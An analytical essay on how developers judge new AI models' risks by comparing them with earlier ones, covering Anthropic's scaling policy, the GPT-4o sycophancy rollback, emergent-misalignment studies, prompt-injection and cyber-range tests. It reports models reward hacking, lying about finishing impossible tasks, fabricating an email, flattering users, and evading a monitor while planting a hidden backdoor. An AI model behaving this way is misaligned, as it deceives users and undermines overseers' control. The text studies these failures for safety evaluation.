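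Effective compute expresses a gain in ability as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Let P(C) be the score the older model's training method reaches with compute C, and let C₀ be the compute the developer used. If the new model scores S, its effective compute relative to the older one is the number K for which P(K × C₀) = S. Suppose the score rises by 5 points with every doubling of compute. A new model that scores 10 points higher has gained two doublings, so K is 4 and the model needs full tests. A model that scores 9 points higher has a K of about 3.5 and doesn't need them.

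Effective compute is a better measure than raw compute, because a developer who finds a more efficient algorithm can produce a much stronger model without using more compute. But Anthropic planned to track it during initial training on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science, which can hide a large rise in one field, just as a general score can. Anthropic also had no way to convert later fine-tuning into effective compute, so it used elapsed time instead.

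The best part of the rule was that it compared each new model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small increases couldn't add up to a large untested one. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model, then releases two more versions, each with twice the effective compute of the one before. Neither is notably more capable than its immediate predecessor, but the second has four times the effective compute of the assessed model, which triggers full tests.

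The six-month limit was originally three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. In the same October 2024 revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between tests and thresholds because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. Google's safety buffer depends on the same kind of estimate.

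### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that the new version met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests. It gives no effective-compute figure, so outsiders could check only how much time had passed. Opus 4.1 would have been close to the original three-month limit.

Anthropic still ran some tests, all automated. There were no trials with human participants, no expert red-teaming and no new testing by government partners before release. Anthropic carried over the outside assessments of Opus 4, which it described as still relevant.

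| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Novel biological engineering questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology task with viral sequence design | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved (of 42) | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Speed-up of code for training AI models | 2.99× | 2.84× |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved (of 35) | 16 | 18 |

The changes are small and go in both directions, as they would if the two models were nearly the same and the tests a bit noisy. The rule was correct on these measures.

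Behaviour changed slightly more. In simulated conversations built around extreme scenarios, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also seemed a little more likely to suspect it was being tested.

Anthropic also measured *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, such as by writing code that prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on four of six measures and better on two. The largest rise was from 9% to 12%, on coding problems that tempt models to cheat, and the largest fall was from 15% to 10%, in one training environment. Both models had the same average, about 18%, so comparing only the averages would have hidden these differences. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to hack in real use, though some of the differences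 may be noise.

The addendum also corrects an error in the results for Opus 4, the reference model. In May, Anthropic had reported that the model cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when instructed not to. The correct figure was 19%, and Opus 4.1 scored 18%. If Anthropic had carried over the published result, it would have understated the new model's rate by more than a factor of three.

A month later, Sonnet 4.5 was a harder case for the rule. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online model summaries that Sonnet 4.5 was not notably more capable either. Yet at speeding up the training of an AI model, it passed the level that Anthropic sets for a human expert, which Opus 4.1 had missed. Anthropic knew this because it had tested Sonnet 4.5 on that task anyway.

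Automated tests can miss a change that appears when people use the model. Anthropic fully assessed Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) reports that the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better, on a suite of biology tasks. But in a trial with experts, it was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors. Their protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail, so Anthropic judged the model to be below its higher threshold for weapons, though it called this conclusion less clear than it would like. Anthropic had skipped trials with people for Opus 4.1.

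### What replaced the numbers

Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must present the evidence on the models' capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

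Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The company doesn't define "significantly" with a number.

The new arrangement has advantages. The reports deal with propensities and safeguards as well as ability, which was all that effective compute measured. They also cover every public model, including those that changed too little to trigger anything under the old rule. Anthropic called effective compute an open research question, so the fourfold limit was probably less exact than it looked.

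Dropping the fourfold limit had a limited effect on what outsiders could check, because Anthropic had not published the figure for Opus 4.1. Outsiders could check the six-month limit, and they can also check the dates of Risk Reports. But under the old policy, Anthropic had to do a comprehensive assessment after six months, which included testing the model without its safety training, putting as much work into elicitation as a realistic attacker would, and forecasting how far scores might rise before the next round. Now Anthropic must produce a report, for which it promises "significant effort" in looking for evidence of risk. It mentions capability tests only as an example, which leaves more room to rely on comparison with earlier models.

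The reference model has also changed, which may matter more than the missing number. Anthropic used to compare a new model with the last one it had comprehensively assessed. It now compares the new model with any model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so each new model can become the reference for the next, even if Anthropic assessed it mostly by comparison. The three doublings in the earlier example could each count as insignificant, at least until the next Risk Report.

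Claude Opus 4.7 shows the effect of the wording. When Anthropic released it in April 2026, the rule was to compare a new model with those in the previous Risk Report. Anthropic found Opus 4.7 significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that report, and published the extra analysis. It probably wouldn't have had to publish that analysis under the July wording, because it had already published a system card for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, and Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7's general release opened up additional ways for the model to cause harm.

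### Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released three models in September and October 2026. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
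|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as reached | Treated as reached | Treated as reached |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Below, with expert red-teaming | Below, by comparison | Below, by comparison |
| Biology safeguards | Broader set | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 |

Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 was below the higher thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, and Opus 5.5 was below those thresholds. On the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. The summary gives no margin of error, and a lead of 1.19 points is very weak evidence about which model is better at a particular dangerous task.

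Results from a test built from real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved also support this conclusion. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Even if Sonnet 5.5 were somewhat better than Opus 5.5 at this work, it would probably still be far from the threshold.

For novel weapons, Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was similar to or below the older Opus 5 and well below Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 had trouble with long, open-ended research tasks. Two models that almost tie on the general index can therefore differ widely in biology, and the biology evidence, rather than the index, supported the decision.

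The finding about Opus 5.5 had direct support but was not certain. Expert red-teamers reported that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users outside the field didn't notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also compares it with Mythos 5.1, from which it differed only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Some of that uncertainty also applies to Sonnet 5.5, though its lower biological ability leaves a wider margin below CB-2.

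Haiku 5.5 was an easier case. Anthropic judged it less capable than Opus 5 on most tests, and well below Opus 5.5 on the index. Because the model was not at the frontier, the company used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, without experts or human participants.

Haiku 5.5 went against the ranking on part of one test, beating both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic discounted this result because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did badly at longer research tasks. This is a sensible argument because it identifies the steps that still hold the model back. Strong prediction isn't enough to develop a weapon if doing so also requires design.

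The case for skipping full tests would be more convincing with a human trial. A user can do the design work personally or give it to another model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends Haiku as a helper for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on coding. Testing Haiku alone doesn't measure what it can do when paired with a person or another model. The trial of Opus 4.5 already showed that people can get more out of a model than its automated biology scores suggest.

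The comparison also affected which safeguards each model has. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 without them because it judged those models weaker in biology. If Haiku's skill with RNA turned out to be useful for harm, users could get that help from Haiku with fewer safeguards than on Opus.

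### The case for relying on a stronger model's results

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends this kind of inference in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* (2026). Sonnet 5 was stronger than Sonnet 4.6 and weaker than Fable 5, both of which had already been assessed. Testers already had good data on models at its level, and the hazard tests mostly showed where it fell in that range. Mowshowitz grants that a faster, cheaper model can offer something new, but thinks this would be worrying only in a strange case.

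This defence is strong when the new model is weaker in every area. Repeating an expert trial on it would occupy scarce experts who could be testing the frontier model instead, and Anthropic's experience with the three-month limit suggests that this trade-off is real. The reference model has also had more scrutiny than a company could easily give every release. METR, an outside group that tests AI systems, examined Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

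The next model, Opus 5, matched or beat Fable 5 on many practical tasks, but Mowshowitz (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) considers it weaker at cyberattack and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. As with Moonshot's filtered Kimi model, a successor could receive that training without ranking any higher, so Mowshowitz's bounds are reliable only if someone has checked them for each hazard.

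Outsiders have published little direct criticism of Anthropic's practice. GovAI complained that Google's framework leaves too much to internal judgement, and the same complaint applies to Anthropic, which decides for itself whether a model is significantly more capable. Anthropic could fairly test how well its rankings predict what experts find by giving Sonnet 5.5 the same expert red-teaming as Opus 5.5 and publishing both results.

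### Inherited caution

Resemblance to an earlier model can also lead a developer to add safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) explains that the model's cyber ability was comparable to Opus 5's, so it became the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, would have been a poor guide. The two models cost the same per token, but Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on a command-line coding test, compared with 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5.

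The CB-1 decisions work the same way and date back to Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% (± 13 points). Those who also had Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42% (± 11), and those with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Partly because of this, Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, and it released Sonnet 4 without them. Opus 4 clearly helped participants, but the trial alone is weaker evidence for treating the two models differently, because their ranges overlap slightly.

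Anthropic carried the precaution over to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It then gathered some direct evidence through the expert trial of Opus 4.5 and a virology trial of Opus 4.6. In the virology trial, people using the model made fewer critical mistakes than people working alone but still couldn't fully succeed. Tests of Opus 4.7 suggested that the model could save even experts substantial time. For later models, Anthropic relied more on comparison, treating Sonnet 5 like Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 as at least as dangerous as the weaker models already in this category. Its evidence for Haiku 5.5 was four automated tests, on which the model scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher.

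The doubt about Opus 4 carried over to these models. More than a year later, in its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether *any* model passed the threshold. It repeated this for Mythos 5.1, although that model's system card states more firmly that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

Still, the reasoning is sound as a precaution. If Opus 4 might be over the threshold, then a model at least as good at the same dangerous tasks might be over it too. This argument gets stronger as models improve, whereas the argument that a new model is safe because an old one was gets weaker. The reasoning is less secure for Sonnet 4.6, which performed "at or below" Opus 4.6 on automated tests and so may be less dangerous. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 inherit their status partly through Sonnet 4.6. But a mistake here mostly means that filters block some legitimate researchers,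 which is much less serious than helping someone make a weapon.

Using the previous Haiku as the reference for Haiku 5.5 would have given the wrong answer. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under its weaker safeguards because the model performed below Sonnet 4 in most areas. A year later, Haiku 5.5 needed the stronger safeguards, even though it shared the Haiku name and had an even lower price.

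### When lower ability is no reassurance

Anthropic itself limits this inference for "alignment risk", its term for the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. It wrote of Haiku 5.5 that "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk".

A new Claude model can pose greater risks than Anthropic's earlier models even when it isn't the company's most capable. Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6 on automated hazard tests, but it was substantially more likely than previous models to take unwanted shortcuts when using a computer. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it. Changing its instructions fixed most of this behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's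 capability frontier.

Anthropic therefore tested Haiku 5.5 directly. It gave the model an ordinary job along with a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden way into a computer system, and had an automated monitor watch for the side task. Haiku almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Part of the gap arose because Haiku often refused to try, so the 6% reflects its willingness as well as its ability.

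Anthropic has inferred the alignment risk of some models by comparing them with two earlier models. Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6 and was less capable than Mythos Preview, so the company concluded that it did not significantly raise the risk beyond the level assessed for Mythos Preview. This reasoning holds if Opus 4.6's propensities were no worse than Mythos Preview's. If they were worse, Opus 4.7 could combine Opus 4.6's less reliable behaviour with much of Mythos Preview's ability, and neither earlier assessment would cover that combination.

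A developer can also change its mind about the reference model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 judged the model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain how its models behave.

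## GPT-4o in April 2025: a small update that changed behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Yet it had done well on almost all of OpenAI's checks.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In the fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that it didn't announce the change in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update". It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so staff had some reason to regard the work as routine.

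### How the update got through

After a model's initial training, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

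A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer earns 1 − 0.5*w* and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so training favours candour as long as *w* is below 0.5. Let *w* start at 0.40, and let two planned changes each add 0.07. Either change alone brings *w* to 0.47, and the candid answer still scores higher. Both together bring it to 0.54, and training starts to reward flattery, a problem that testing each change separately wouldn't reveal.

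OpenAI tested the combined update, and the results of its prepared tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI uses red-teaming and severe-harm tests mainly on frontier models and risky new products, so a routine update would normally get neither. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

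The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But these tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the update on the same kind of rating, so a good result was partly a sign that the training had worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to "look preferable" to the people judging them, without making the answers better. Such a model should do well in a test of what people prefer.

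The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the favourable scores ahead of this impression and launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's conversations with ChatGPT develop over time. Some of the results were serious. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

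The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

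OpenAI then changed its review process so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

### What the testers noticed

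OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They could presumably compare the update with both the Spec and earlier versions they had used. Some noticed that the tone and style had changed, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and they didn't clearly identify it. They had found a difference between the two versions, part of what Hesse calls the negative analogy, but didn't know whether it was relevant to risk.

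When testers felt uneasy about the update, OpenAI could have delayed the launch to find out what felt wrong. A few long conversations between the model and people seeking approval might have been enough. This would have been a more modest response than a rule of always trusting testers over scores. The case for such a rule is weak because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, and their intuition is only as good as the feedback that shaped it.

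Prepared tests have a different weakness, because developers often write them around failures they have already seen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of difficult conversations built around cases that the company's existing models had handled badly. Another of its tests uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. Such tests can show whether a new model still has old problems, but they can also make the model look safer than it is.

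Suppose the old model fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the developer turns those 100 into a test. The new model also fails in 100 of the 10,000, but only 20 of those are conversations where the old model failed. The new model fails as often as the old one, but its 80% score on the test looks like a big improvement because the test leaves out the 80 conversations with new failures.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI took a broad sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.4, replaced the last answer in each with one from GPT-5.5, and had software label the new answers. This can reveal failures that the old model never had. However, everything before the last answer still comes from a conversation with GPT-5.4, so the method can't show where a long conversation with GPT-5.5 would have gone. For mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI also simulates whole conversations that change in response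 to what the model writes, which is much closer to what it needed in April 2025.

### Why behaviour may carry over less well than ability

Successive versions of a model often share the initial training that gives them much of their knowledge and skill. Their manner and their willingness to do certain things depend more on later training, which developers revise often. The division is rough because later training also adds ability, but it suggests that a modest change in rewards can make two versions behave differently while their abilities remain similar.

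For example, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 lied about completing it in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Assuming that GPT-5.5 would lie as often as GPT-5.4 would have understated the rate by a factor of four. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the change was specific to this kind of situation.

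Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about topics unrelated to code.

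How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how broadly the behaviour had changed, though 6% is still a lot for a model that had learned only to write bad code.

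Betley's team also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another learned from insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this "educational" model writes insecure code about as often as the misaligned one but normally behaves well elsewhere. A developer who compared only how these two models write code would think they were nearly identical.

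OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are harder to find in training data.

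Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Misalignment tended to appear late, after a model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided any measurable amount while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the problem as an avoidable result of overtraining. They are probably right for many cases, but a developer has to measure misalignment during training to know when to stop.

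### Where a changed model misbehaves

That measurement may not be easy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. But when they added an instruction to format the answer like code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

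A model trained on ordinary recipes and on fish recipes that contained poison showed the same pattern. The poisoned recipes made up a fifth of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a general test of truthfulness that didn't mention fish.

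These results also qualify a hopeful finding by Wang and colleagues, who cut a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a question looked like code. Brief training on good examples may stop the misbehaviour that testers look for without removing its cause.

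Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after training on bad data, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they would give such advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening them. But training on the villainous stories that seem to underlie these patterns did not reliably cause misalignment unless their content was rewritten as questions and answers.

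Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the internal representation of the original model, before the bad training. Questions closer to the training data later got worse answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average. The correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Their account still fits the fishing trip rather well.

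If the bad training data changes the model's whole character, a safety team should be able to detect the change with general questions. If the effect weakens as questions become less like that data, the team needs to know what changed in training and ask questions close to it. The second approach seems safer because it works in either case. For the GPT-4o update, it would have meant testing conversations in which users wanted approval, because the new reward signal measured approval.

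These experiments are quite different from the GPT-4o update. Betley, Wang and the others used deliberately bad data, while OpenAI was trying to make its model more pleasant. The experiments don't explain the sycophancy, but they show that a short period of further training can change behaviour widely, including in areas nobody thought to test.

### Testing new models with old attacks

Red-teamers also rely on earlier models when they reuse attacks that worked before. Anthropic placed Claude Haiku 5.5 below its higher capability thresholds by comparing it with stronger models, but tested its resistance to *prompt injection* directly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic reports two tests, both involving the security company Gray Swan.

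| Test | What the figure counts | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained on previous Claude models: coding | Share of attempts that succeeded | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| Same attacker: computer use | Share of attempts that succeeded | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| Separate benchmark: overall | Chance of success within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |
| Separate benchmark: computer use | Chance of success within 15 attempts | – | 24.4% |

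For the first test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against previous Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. Haiku 5.5 resisted almost every attempt. On the benchmark, though, attackers succeeded in about a quarter of computer-use cases.

Part of the gap comes from counting differently. An attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15, if the attempts are independent. Under the same assumption, a 24.4% chance within 15 attempts corresponds to about 1.8% per attempt, which is at least 18 times the rate in the first test. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so this conversion is only a rough guide. The two tests also used different scenarios and attacks, which probably explains the rest of the gap and means that neither figure is Haiku 5.5's overall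 failure rate.

The first test may also exaggerate the improvement between the two models. The attacker had learned what worked on earlier Claude models, which gave it an advantage against Haiku 4.5 that it might not have against a newer model. Anthropic could check this by having Gray Swan train a fresh attacker on Haiku 5.5 and comparing its success rate with the old attacker's. Haiku 5.5 also did far better than Haiku 4.5 on the benchmark, which is some independent evidence that it improved.

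An old attack that succeeds demonstrates a weakness in the new model, but one that fails shows only that this particular attack no longer works, perhaps because the new model's training included examples of it. For example, outside red-teamers confirmed that later versions of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards resisted previously observed methods better. Yet experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed only six hours to develop a new method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

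### How people choose what to try

Human red-teamers have borrowed attacks from one another since ChatGPT appeared. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly as a hobby or out of curiosity. People posted successful attacks online within hours of a new model's release, and a few large collections became standard resources, even for the companies that built the models. Inie and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 participants in which writing something similar to an existing attack was one of three main approaches. An attack that worked on the last model is an obvious place to start, but this means many testers may be trying the same narrow range of attacks.

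Employers also influence what red-teamers look for. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that red-teamers at outside contractors tended to see their job as simulating attacks to find technical risks, while those at technology companies described it more as interpreting a model's responses and considering the people who use it. Those at technology companies seem better placed to notice sycophancy, although the study did not test this.

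For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Some write new prompts, while others adapt existing collections and inherit earlier ideas of what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that these ideas often leave out who the user is, the setting, and how risk can build up over several turns of conversation. Those omissions closely match the GPT-4o case, in which no attacker was involved and the flattery did the most harm to people who were already vulnerable.

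The instructions testers receive may also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions varied. Attackers did better when the instructions described the risk very broadly or very specifically than when they fell in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they explicitly defined it. The attackers were AI models, and all the instructions derived from five original texts, so these particular effects may not hold for people. But the general point is plausible, and OpenAI's experience supports it. Its testers were not told to look for sycophancy, and they reported a problem with tone.

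### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro

In April 2025, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it was "not a frontier model". This version of the "no more capable" inference is reasonable for severe hazards if the company has already tested stronger models, but it doesn't cover behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the same mixture with 20% insecure code, then asked for answers formatted like code. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.3%. This shows that the two models can respond differently to the same training, though not that the ordinary GPT-4.1 was less safe. OpenAI may well have tested GPT-4.1's behaviour before release, but without a system card, outsiders couldn't see the results.

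A year later, OpenAI had a much better basis for comparison. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as GPT-5.5, but it does more computation in parallel when it answers. OpenAI treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where the extra computation could affect the risk.

Identical weights are good evidence for similar behaviour, since no further training has changed the model, but they are weaker evidence for equal ability. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, four independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 76% of the time. A system that makes four attempts and can recognise a correct answer will therefore do much better than one that makes a single attempt.

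The separate tests found some differences of this kind. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. In biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. Both gains over GPT-5.4 were well below the 30-point jump at which OpenAI had decided to investigate further. OpenAI was already treating the launch as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk and applying the corresponding safeguards, so Pro's extra ability made little difference to the release. It would have mattered more if GPT-5.5 had been just below the "High" level and OpenAI had relied on GPT-5.5's results alone.

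## The UK cyber tests of 2026: a predecessor's failure as a guide

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time it tried to break into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got in on every run it finished. The institute published both results together, so nobody could have used the older model's failures on this network to judge the newer one safe. But many of the findings that Google and Anthropic carried over also recorded a reference model's failure at a dangerous task.

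### Two practice networks

The AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks it calls "cyber ranges". A model has to attack a range from start to finish without human help, deciding what to do next and recovering when something goes wrong. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network with a way in that the designers left on purpose. The attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours.

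In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish.

The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. The two versions had the same name, and the institute reported on them about a month apart.

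Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time the designers did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

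| Model | Range | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
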